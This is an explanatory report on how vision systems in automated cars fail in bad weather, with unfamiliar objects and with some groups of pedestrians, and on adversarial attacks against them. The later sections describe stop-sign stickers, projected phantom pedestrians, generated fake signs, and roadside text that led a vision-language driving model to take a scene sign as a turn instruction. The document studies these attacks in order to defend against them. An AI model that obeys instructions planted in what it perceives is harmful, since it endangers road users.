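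Lambertenghi and colleagues then tested the same network in real conditions on a longer stretch of the street. They did three runs in each of four conditions: wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops. The network completed one of the 12 runs. It failed all three with real raindrops, although it had coped with the artificial ones.

The team also trained a second version on the original images plus an equal number with random disturbances. This version completed all 12 runs and kept closer to the intended path in normal conditions. The improvement is large, but a version with a true failure rate of 22% would still complete 12 runs in a row about one time in 20. The network was also trained on the same street where it was tested, so the result supports this kind of training but doesn't show how reliable it would make a car elsewhere.

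### How far training for one condition helps in others

The network was retrained on many kinds of disturbance, but training on only one kind helps much less. Michaelis and colleagues cite an experiment by Robert Geirhos and others in which training on one artificial corruption did not improve results on other types. Sakaridis and colleagues ran a similar test with real weather, training one segmentation model on each ACDC condition and testing it on all four.

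| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on fog images raised the night score by 16 points, compared with 34 for training on night images. Some of those 16 points probably came from the network adapting to the camera and country, which all the ACDC images share and the Cityscapes images do not. Training on rain or snow images helped more with the other condition. Training one network on all four conditions generally worked better than training a separate network for each, and raised HRNet's overall score from 70.9 to 75.0.

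### Counting the combinations

Separate tests in rain and at night do not cover a rainy night. ACDC has this gap by design, because each recording shows only one of its four conditions. Testers can find such gaps by measuring situation coverage, the share of possible combinations of conditions that their tests include. To identify those combinations, they list the relevant factors, divide each into a few states, form every combination and remove the impossible ones.

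Suppose a team considers three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and a clean or dirty lens, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The team rules out the two with low sun in dense fog, because the sun would not dazzle the camera. The table shows which of the remaining 16 it has tested.

| Light | Dry | Rain | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Clean and dirty lens | Clean and dirty lens | Clean lens only |
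| Low sun | Clean lens only | Neither | Impossible |
| Night | Clean and dirty lens | Clean lens only | Neither |

The tests cover nine of the 16 combinations, or 56%. One test drive in fog at night would raise that figure, but another million images at dry midday would not, because the tests already cover that combination. Instead of testing in night fog, the team could exclude it from the operational design domain.

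Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) use such grids to write safety requirements in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. For example, they extend the pedestrian-crossing requirement from AMLAS with the exact combinations of factors in which it applies. Their factors concern the camera, including a misaligned lens, ageing electronics, scratches, low light and a distorting windscreen. They sort these factors into five groups, which have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. The third group, which covers wear and damage in use, would have 144 if they had not excluded contradictory combinations.

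The five grids contain only 252 combinations in total, but each grid covers a single group. Scratches and low light are in different groups, so no grid includes a scratched lens at night. A grid covering all five groups would have about 81 million combinations, far too many to test. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to later work.

Coverage also depends on how finely the tester divides each factor. If "rain" includes everything from drizzle to a cloudburst, one scene with drizzle is enough to fill the cell. Coverage doesn't measure whether the car passed. An authority would need the percentage of cells filled, the score in each cell and the number of independent scenes behind each score.

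### What the remedies recover and cost

Developers have three main ways to reduce the losses. The cheapest is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, as in the Volkswagen experiment. Michaelis and colleagues repainted photographs in the textures of randomly chosen paintings so that their detector would rely more on shape. Training on both the original and repainted images raised its score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2, and in dense artificial fog from 18.7 to 26.2. The score on clean images fell by 0.1 points, and the method adds no computation in the car. But on real night images, the score rose only from 21.5 to 22.5.

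More recent methods also tend to gain more on artificial images than on real ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) improved segmentation by 2.3 to 6.3 points on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and by up to 3.8 points on real images from ACDC. For a detector in rain, the gain was 1.6 points at night and 0.4 at dusk. More encouragingly, a driving model in *GWMDriveVLA* trained with one level of blur and one level of darkness also held up better at other levels of both.

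Domain adaptation trains a network on unlabelled images of the new conditions. Typically, a slowly updated copy of the network, called the teacher, labels the images, and the network trains on the labels the teacher is confident about. This avoids a lot of manual labelling. At 3.3 hours per image, labelling ACDC's 1,600 training images took about 5,300 hours. But if the teacher confidently labels snowy pavement as road, the network learns the same mistake. In 2021, six of the eight methods tested on ACDC scored below the same network without adaptation, and training on 100 labelled images improved the score more than the best method did.

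Li and colleagues try to make the labels less dependent on appearance. They copy patches that the teacher recognises easily over difficult patches of the same class, such as clear road over snowy road, and train the network to make the same prediction. This raised the scores of otherwise identical networks by 1.3 to 2.0 points, so most of the progress to 75.7 came from earlier methods and the stronger backbone. As a side effect, the network scored only 77.4 for sky, while an earlier method with a lower overall average reached 95.6. Li and colleagues suspect that their method works less well on very dark nights.

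Image restoration is meant to remove fog or rain from the image before the network detects objects. This takes time on every frame and can smooth away the fine detail that makes a distant pedestrian recognisable. A restoration program may also work on only one kind of disturbance. If the weather has hidden something completely, the restored version is only a guess. Training restoration and segmentation together can help. *Ultra* (2026) does this and raises one method's score on ACDC from 68.0 to 73.0.

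Leta and colleagues restore images only during training. They add a branch to their network that learns to reconstruct the clear picture from a foggy one, so it has to find features that are still detectable in fog. The developer then removes the part that reconstructs the picture and keeps the part that finds the features. On a small embedded computer, the extra branch cut the speed of one network from 350 to 205 frames a second, still far more than a 30-frame-per-second camera needs. In dense artificial fog, that network's score rose from 56.1 to 74.1, while its score in clear weather fell by 0.9 points.

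Accuracy was lower in real fog than in artificial fog. Leta and colleagues took two versions trained only on artificial fog and tested them on 40 images of real fog in Zurich. The better version scored 53.5. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 46.8, even though it had the advantage of training on unlabelled pictures of Zurich fog. The better version still scored about 20 points lower than it had in artificial fog, probably in part because the streets were unfamiliar.

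## Objects and people missing from the training data

Even in clear weather, a car can meet something that was not in its vision model's training images. Researchers call such things out-of-distribution objects. The benchmark website *Anomaly Instance Segmentation* gives a deer or a cardboard box in the middle of the road as typical examples. Each kind is rare, but together they matter. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2004 figure of 25,000 crashes a year in the United States due to road debris. Training data can also include too few images of some groups of people, or none at all, which may make a detector more likely to miss a child or a wheelchair user.

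### Why a sofa can become road

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes normally has to give every pixel one of 19 labels, even if the pixel belongs to a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network labelled "person" with high confidence. That error might do no harm, because the car would brake for a person too, but labelling an obstacle "road" would be dangerous. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) explains that networks learn to account for the large, familiar parts of a scene and can be biased towards them, so a network could well label a low grey sofa surrounded by asphalt as road.

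The network's confidence may give no warning. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score z for every class. A function called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

Suppose a network has only three classes and gives a sofa pixel raw scores of 5 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives road a probability of 148.4/158.5, or 94%. Much lower raw scores of −5, −8 and −9 would also give 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. One class can therefore get a high probability even if none of them fits. A network can be well calibrated on ordinary streets, with its confidence matching how often it is right, and still be confidently wrong about a sofa.

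### Ways to find unfamiliar objects

The simplest method flags pixels where the network's highest class probability is low. Its anomaly score is S = 1 − max<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>, which is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 for the sofa pixel. A kerb pixel with raw scores of 3 for road, 2.5 for pavement and 0 for person has a 60% probability of road, so its anomaly score is 0.40. Any threshold low enough to flag the sofa pixel would also flag the kerb pixel.

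To detect objects or people missing from the training data, developers can train several networks and measure how much they disagree, or compare one network's internal features for a new image with those it produced for the training images. Blum and colleagues tested several such methods in 2019 and found none accurate enough for safety-critical use.

Training with foreign objects works better. The developer pastes objects such as dogs and chairs from everyday photographs into street scenes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes at those pixels. With 19 classes, each then gets about 5%, and the anomaly score rises to 0.95. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* that this kind of training outperformed other recent methods.

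A network trained on images with pasted-in objects may learn to spot the pasted textures rather than objects that do not belong on the road. Mu and colleagues give the example of a traffic cone, which is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. They cut background objects out of Cityscapes images, placed them on the road and had people remove implausible results, which left more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images raised their model's average precision on one test set from 92.1% to 94.1%.

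Retraining can also make the network worse at its main task. When Blum and colleagues trained a network with an extra class for unknown things, its mean intersection over union on ordinary Cityscapes images fell from 80.3 to 70.4. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore sorts methods partly by whether they change the original network. Mu and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained only an added branch.

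Reconstruction methods use a second network to redraw the scene from the first network's labels. If the first network labels a sofa on the road as "road", the second draws asphalt there, and comparing the drawing with the photograph reveals the difference. A variant for detecting obstacles covers patches of the road and fills them in from their surroundings. These methods need a lot of computation and must be trained to ignore harmless differences such as shadows.

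Many newer methods build on networks that propose whole regions, called masks, and give each one class probabilities. A class's score at a pixel is the sum, over all masks, of the mask's strength there times its probability of being that class. Suppose a mask with a 99% probability of being road has a strength of only 0.05 at the sofa, and one with a 90% probability of being a car has a strength of 0.1. Road then scores about 0.05 and car 0.09. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class score, or 0.91. Unlike softmax probabilities, the class scores do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at the sofa.

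Open-vocabulary models such as CLIP link images to words. CLIP converts images and descriptions into numbers, which are similar when the two match. A developer can therefore compare part of a street scene with "sofa" or "deer" without retraining the model, but somebody still has to choose the words. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added image-text matching to an existing mask-based method and raised its average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of real road hazards, from 46.0 to 69.5. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 75.0 on the same set after adding prompts for out-of-distribution objects. Mu and colleagues add that such models have no explicit mechanism for checking whether an object belongs where it is.

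A car does not always have to recognise an object to avoid it. Pinggera and colleagues, most of them at Daimler, used two cameras to test whether each small patch of the scene lay flat like a road or stood upright. Their method detected obstacles as low as 5 cm at 20 metres, regardless of type. That range is useful in a town but too short for a motorway, where a car at 120 km/h covers 20 metres in 0.6 seconds.

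### Three benchmarks and two scores

Pinggera and colleagues published the Lost and Found dataset, with 2,104 annotated frames from 112 stereo sequences. They placed 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, on real roads. Nine of the objects in the test set do not appear in the training set.

One part of Fishyscapes uses recordings from Lost and Found, and the other parts were made by pasting objects into Cityscapes images. Blum and colleagues removed the Lost and Found sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both. In the pasted images, the editing can greatly affect a method's score. Between March and June 2019, the team used new objects and blended them in more carefully, and one method's average precision fell from 78.9 to 41.9.

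*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs and keeps the labels secret. Its anomaly track has 100 web images with 26 types of unfamiliar object, which can appear anywhere in the picture. Its obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and scores predictions only within the road area.

Both benchmarks use average precision, here calculated over pixels instead of boxes. Random guessing scores the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 14% on the anomaly track and 0.3% on the obstacle track. The other score is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary pixels a method flags when its threshold is lowered until it flags 95% of the anomalous ones.

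The table gives results from Chan and colleagues for the first three methods and from Mu and colleagues for the rest.

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score (2021) | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% |
| Reconstruction (2021) | 52.3 | 25.9% | 37.2 | 4.7% |
| Training with foreign objects (2021) | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% |
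| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 | 7.7% | 94.5 | 0.05% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 | 4.7% | 94.4 | 0.10% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 54.3% | 88.9 | 0.30% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |

Methods have improved greatly since 2021, but none is best on every benchmark. PixOOD has a false-alarm rate of 54.3% on the anomaly track, yet Mu and colleagues list it at 0.54% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Their own method, LARAD, has a rate of 2.5% on the anomaly track and 11.6% on Fishyscapes. They attribute the higher rate to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. An authority that accepted a single benchmark score could approve a detector that is poor at finding small objects such as bricks, or one that raises many false alarms on unfamiliar streets.

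### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

A Lost and Found frame has 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, or about 2.1 million. If 39% of them show clear road, as in the obstacle track, about 820,000 pixels can cause a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 16.6%, the softmax score would wrongly flag about 136,000 of them in every frame, too many for a car to drive with. LARAD, with a rate of 0.07%, would wrongly flag about 570.

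Software can discard 570 wrongly flagged pixels if they are scattered. The benchmark's standard procedure ignores patches of fewer than 50 pixels on the obstacle track. If the 570 pixels form one block, it is as large as a box about 31 cm wide and high would appear to the Lost and Found camera at 30 metres, and the car may brake for it. A method that wrongly flags 57,000 pixels in one frame and none in the other 99 also has the same average rate. LARAD's false alarms include a carriage and some distant mountains.

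Detecting 95% of anomalous pixels is also different from detecting 95% of objects, because nearby objects cover far more pixels than distant ones. Chan and colleagues therefore counted objects too. The best method of 2021 had an average precision of 85.1% on the obstacle track, but at its standard threshold it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even though an overlap of just over 25% counted as a detection.

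Speed is another constraint. LARAD takes 73 milliseconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels one metre in that time. Mu and colleagues quote 183 to 367 milliseconds for four other methods on different hardware.

Most of these figures come from fairly good viewing conditions. The obstacle track includes some night and snow scenes, but Chan and colleagues left another 85 images of night and extreme weather out of their experiments because those images differed too much from the rest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) calls the lack of varied weather and driving scenes a critical gap and proposes a benchmark to fill it. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025), Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues test methods in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings and in low light. They conclude that methods still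 need to get better at handling changes in surroundings and at segmenting both small and large objects.

### Which people detectors miss

A detector that has a class for people may still recognise some people less reliably than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. Two annotators labelled the age and sex of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, so these pedestrians were relatively easy to detect. Skin-tone labels came from one American dataset, BDD100K. The table shows the average share of pedestrians that the eight detectors missed.

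| Group | Pedestrians | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 8,805 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 7,265 | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 2,724 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 789 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The age gap is by far the largest, and every detector showed it. Even Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 26.6% of children, compared with 5.1% of adults. The night figure of 63% for children is less certain. The published percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in night images, so chance could shift the figure by about ten points either way.

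Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller in the image. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of having few children in the training data. A sharper camera would help with small size, while more pictures of children would help with a lack of examples.

Women were at a disadvantage only at night, when six of the eight detectors missed a significantly larger share of women than of men. The average difference between skin tones was not statistically significant by day or by night, but the direction of the difference varied by detector. RetinaNet missed 8.3% of light-skinned and 4.4% of dark-skinned pedestrians, while CSP missed 61.4% and 64.8%, respectively.

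The first version of the study, posted in August 2023, reported that detection was 7.52 percentage points worse for dark-skinned people. The 2024 revision found a difference of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, so the study no longer supports claims of a large skin-tone gap. The age gap barely changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

### Posture and wheelchairs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined how posture affects detection, using 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. It tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12. The detectors tended to miss pedestrians more often when their legs were together, their arms were straight or they were seen from the side. Missing people seen from the side matters most, because they are often crossing the road.

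Rarity does not fully explain these differences. About 75% of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. Hidden legs had a larger effect. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet's miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden than when it was visible, but only about four points higher when the nose was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about nine points. Detectors may therefore be more likely to miss people who step out from behind parked cars, which can hide their legs. The study had no separate group for people who were crouching or had fallen, so it doesn't show how well detectors find someone lying in the road.

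Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. A developer who tests on these datasets cannot calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users without adding labels.

Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and labelled more than 28,000 images in nine categories. They trained seven detectors on the images, and the best had a mean average precision of 49.5 out of 100. This score falls when a detector misses someone, but also when it finds a cane user and labels them an ordinary pedestrian, so it does not show how many people the detector missed. The volunteers were students, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole in a car park, so the results do not predict how a car would perform.

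A detector that labels a wheelchair user "pedestrian" may be good enough for braking, provided the car gets the distance right. A system that judges distance by assuming everyone is as tall as a standing adult would place a seated person or a child too far away.

Checks for unfamiliar objects can increase the danger to unusual-looking people. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, ignored objects that its check flagged as unfamiliar, and so rejected many images of a road worker. A car that slows down for unfamiliar objects would protect him but would also brake unnecessarily more often. An authority therefore needs to know how often the car flags objects and what it does next.

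### Do more data and larger models solve the problem?

Larger models have helped a great deal. LARAD, which builds on the large pretrained network DINOv2, achieves far better results than those of 2021. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) combines a pretrained model's confidence with estimated depth, without further training. It does well on obstacles on the road but not on anomalies elsewhere, which it was not designed to find. Broad training data also seem to help with detecting people. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, Cascade R-CNN had the fewest misses and the smallest differences between postures. Its developers had pretrained it on several large, varied datasets before specialising it in pedestrians.

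A detector that misses fewer people overall can still have a larger gap between groups. In Li and colleagues' study, Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer children than MGAN did, but its gap between children and adults was 21 points, compared with 13 for MGAN.

Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how well large models handle things they have not seen in training. The photographs in the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track came from the web, as do the images used to train many large models. A model may therefore have seen many pictures of an object that counts as unfamiliar only because Cityscapes has no class for it. Chan, Lis and colleagues say that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and that their dataset is far too small to represent every type of anomaly.

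Objects not seen in training also remain a major challenge for current 3D perception systems. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) found this in *DriveOSS*, using 52 real driving scenes they recorded with several kinds of sensor, including at night and in rain and snow.

Large fleets can collect many rare cases, but this helps less the more kinds of rare object there are. Abrecht and colleagues warn that rare events, taken together, can remain too likely to neglect. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare object, and a car meets each kind once every 100 billion km on average. It then meets a rare object of some kind about every 100,000 km. A fleet that has driven a billion km will have met only about 1% of the kinds, so nearly every rare object it meets next will be new to it.

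## Whether deliberate deception of cameras is a practical threat

Unfamiliar objects and bad weather mislead vision models by accident, but people can also design images, called adversarial examples, to mislead them. In tests, such images have made production cars display false speed limits and brake for people who were not there. But many attacks that work on a laboratory network fail on a production car. It also seems easier to make a car detect something false than to hide something real from it.

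### Why a chosen change works when random noise does not

A network's score for "stop sign" depends on small contributions from many pixels. In a simplified example, a sign covers 100 × 100 pixels, and changing any pixel's brightness by 1% moves the score up or down by one unit. If all 10,000 pixels change at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 = 100 units. Someone who knows the network can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, which moves the score by 10,000 units. A person would hardly notice either set of changes, because no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%.

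Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they behave roughly like one when the input changes only slightly. On the road, however, an attacker cannot control every pixel, because distance, angle and light affect what reaches the sensor. Physical attacks therefore usually rely on larger changes that people can see but have no reason to worry about, such as stickers.

Networks also use different features of a sign than people do. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make fake stop signs that lacked a real sign's shape, colour, text or pattern, or all four. When only the text was missing, 82% of the fakes still fooled the detector, but people recognised only 19% as stop signs. When all four features were missing, 54% fooled the detector and people recognised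 16%. People recognised only 28% to 37% of the fakes that lacked just the shape, colour or pattern, so they rely on more than the text.

### From stickers to a production car

Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and others put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a neural network mistake it for a different sign of their choice. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that this worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that the network read the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

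That network was a classifier, which only has to name a sign in a picture. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the full camera image. A reply later that year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). But two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs had consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving.

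### Pedestrians made of light

An attacker can use an ordinary picture instead of a carefully calculated pattern if the car accepts the picture as a real object. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance system that issues warnings. The Tesla braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road after a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye system gave false notifications for signs that were projected or shown on a billboard.

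Nassi and his co-authors argue that these are not ordinary software bugs, because nobody had trained the networks to tell real objects from pictures of them. The Tesla reacted to projected objects that its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not detect, and the team suspects it was following a "better safe than sorry" policy. A second sensor gives no protection against false objects if the car brakes whenever the camera alone reports one. These results are from 2020, and Tesla has since replaced much of its software, so they do not show how its current cars would react.

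### What carries over to production cars

Published attacks succeeded much less often on the sign recognition in commercial cars than results on academic models had suggested. One reason is that an image designed to fool one network may not fool another. Ma and colleagues compared their method, DiffSign, with two earlier ways of making fake stop signs. They tested each on eight detectors, then in ten simulated drives, and asked 121 people whether they saw a real stop sign.

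| Fake stop sign | Success on the detector used to design it | Average on the seven others | People who saw a real stop sign | Simulated drives in which the car stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIB, a pattern of altered pixels | 98.6% | 5.4% | 21% | 0 of 10 |
| NDD, a generated image without text | 8.3% | 16.3% | 26% | 0 of 10 |
| DiffSign, a generated image | 82.2% | 82.8% | 21% | 10 of 10 |

SIB works almost every time against the network its designers had access to, but rarely against others. It also worked only within about 15 metres, whereas a detector recognised DiffSign from 30 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds, which leaves little time for a detection to affect its driving.

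Another likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, and the car records 30 frames as it approaches. If the frames are independent and one correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign, the attack succeeds on only 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%, of approaches. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that the car recognises in 5% of frames would be stored on 79% of approaches. Neighbouring frames are not independent, and a car may require several readings, so the true figures will differ. But memory generally makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to plant a false one. A success rate per frame, like the 84.8% for the stickers, can therefore be a poor guide to what a car will do.

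Ma and colleagues took this memory into account when they tested cars from two unnamed leading brands. They drove past each fake sign ten times, with it either ahead of the car or to the side. After every run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. In 97% of runs, the display showed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning of children crossing, although the team had designed the images without access to either car's software.

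This is strong evidence that false signs can work on production cars, but it comes from one sunny afternoon. The observer in the back seat recorded only what the car displayed, not whether it slowed down. A driver can ignore a false limit that is only displayed, but if the car adjusts its speed to the sign, a false limit of 5 km/h on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

### End-to-end models and new ways to mislead them

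An attacker can place misleading images in front of an end-to-end model's cameras, even though the model may have no separate sign detector to fool. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on recorded drives. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one drive examined separately, the collision rate of two planners doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%, which could mean only one more collision in six cases. The patches never made the planners on that drive leave the road or enter the wrong lane.

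Such results may not carry over to a complete car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but did not change how the whole system drove, because tracking and planning made up for the misses. It also cites a case where a patch on the road made a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. Lane centring corrects the steering continuously, so an error can take effect within moments.

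Other studies therefore run closed-loop tests. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks that use sound to blur the camera image, electromagnetic interference and artificial ghost objects, and proposes a program to detect such attacks. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead displays images meant to lead the victim to a place the attacker chose while it appears to drive normally.

Driving models that understand language may also treat text in the scene as an instruction. The Decoder described tests in which a model that normally braked for pedestrians began a risky turn when a sign read "Turn left", even though it still recognised the people. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that patches on roadside structures cut one such model's pedestrian detection by 71.1 percentage points. These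 were research models, so the results should concern developers but don't measure the danger on today's roads.

Deliberate deception can also distort distance estimates. A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two cameras and uses the offset between its two positions to calculate how far away it is. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, a point 30 metres away has an offset of 1,000 × 0.3 / 30 = 10 pixels. If the point belongs to a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels, an offset of 15 pixels matches equally well, and the system may place the object at 20 metres. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the car behind placed part of it close enough to trigger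 a response such as braking.

A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker, which is why Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, called it "a safety problem". Her team changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong offset, which helps with both accidental and deliberate patterns.

### Why not just remove the sign?

Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can cut down the stop sign without any knowledge of neural networks. A January 2020 preprint of *Phantom of the ADAS* said that nobody had yet encountered deliberate camera deception outside research. Earlier methods usually required expertise and a visit to the scene, where somebody might see the attacker. Nassi and colleagues warned that projectors and hacked billboards could make both unnecessary.

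The main answer to the sceptics is that people notice a missing sign and can report it, whereas an altered sign may look normal to everyone who passes. It could stay in place for weeks and affect every car that runs the same software. A driver using driver assistance who sees an ordinary stop sign might also be slow to realise that the car will not stop.

The strength of this answer depends on how normal the altered object looks. Only 41% of people in Ma and colleagues' survey thought the DiffSign images were likely to appear in daily life, but few people would report a strange picture on a wall as a road hazard. For driver assistance, the sceptics are probably right that ordinary vandalism is the greater danger at present. A driverless fleet is a more attractive target, because one image could stop many cars and there may be nobody on board who can override them.

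### Defences and their limits

Adversarial training adds misleading images, with the correct labels, to the training data. After each round, the developer makes new images that fool the updated network and trains on those too. This makes the network harder to fool with the attacks used in training, but it may help little against other kinds. Similarly, filters that look for the unnatural patterns of older attacks may help little against newer ones. Ma and colleagues point out that their images contain few such patterns.

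Nassi and colleagues built a defence that uses only the camera. Four small networks assess a detected object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, and the system combines their outputs to classify the object as real or phantom. In tests, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real object. A developer would still need a much larger test before letting a car ignore objects classified as phantoms, because ignoring a real pedestrian is far more dangerous than braking for a projected one.

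Checking that a sign stays in view over time is simpler. A camera that records 30 frames a second captures a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds in about four frames, so a car that required a sign to appear in five frames would ignore it. This check does not stop a printed sign that stays in view, but the car can compare such a sign with a map and reject, for example, a limit of 5 km/h on an open motorway. However, the map may not include temporary signs at roadworks, so the car cannot ignore every sign that contradicts it. Abrecht and colleagues also list sensor fusion as a defence, though radar cannot read what is printed on a sign.

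None of these defences rules out a cleverer attack. A certified bound does, but only within a stated limit. One way to obtain it is to add random noise to many copies of an image and let the network vote on them. If a share p of the copies gets the winning label, no change smaller than R can alter the result of the vote:

R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, where each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

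This limit is very small. A sign of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. If an attacker spread the change evenly, each value could move by only 0.0034, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a combined change of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is about three times the limit. Even the smallest visible sticker is therefore likely to fall outside the guarantee.

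Stronger noise can raise the limit but hides detail that the network uses. Running the network on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each frame would also be hard in a moving car. Other methods certify a network against any patch up to a given size by checking its answer with different parts of the picture covered. Both approaches guarantee only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct.

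### Where UN Regulation 155 stops

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity part of type approval. A maker must run an audited security management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and deal with them throughout the vehicle's life. These requirements suit attacks in which somebody breaks into a car's software or data connections, but an altered sign involves no break-in, and the camera and computer still work as the maker intended.

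*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the regulation does not address the specific weaknesses of AI. The team, from the car supplier ZF, Germany's federal security office and a testing firm, proposed 50 requirements to fill the gap and tried three of them on a sign classifier it had trained on 43 types of German sign.

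One requirement was that the classifier stay above 90% accuracy in a worst case defined by the auditor. It failed both in simulated heavy rain, with 79% accuracy, and under a digital attack, with 21%. It passed another check, on whether its decisions depended on the sign rather than the background. A network can therefore base its decisions on the sign and still be easy to deceive. The 21% is not an estimate for production cars, because this was a basic network without special protection and the attack altered image files rather than real signs.

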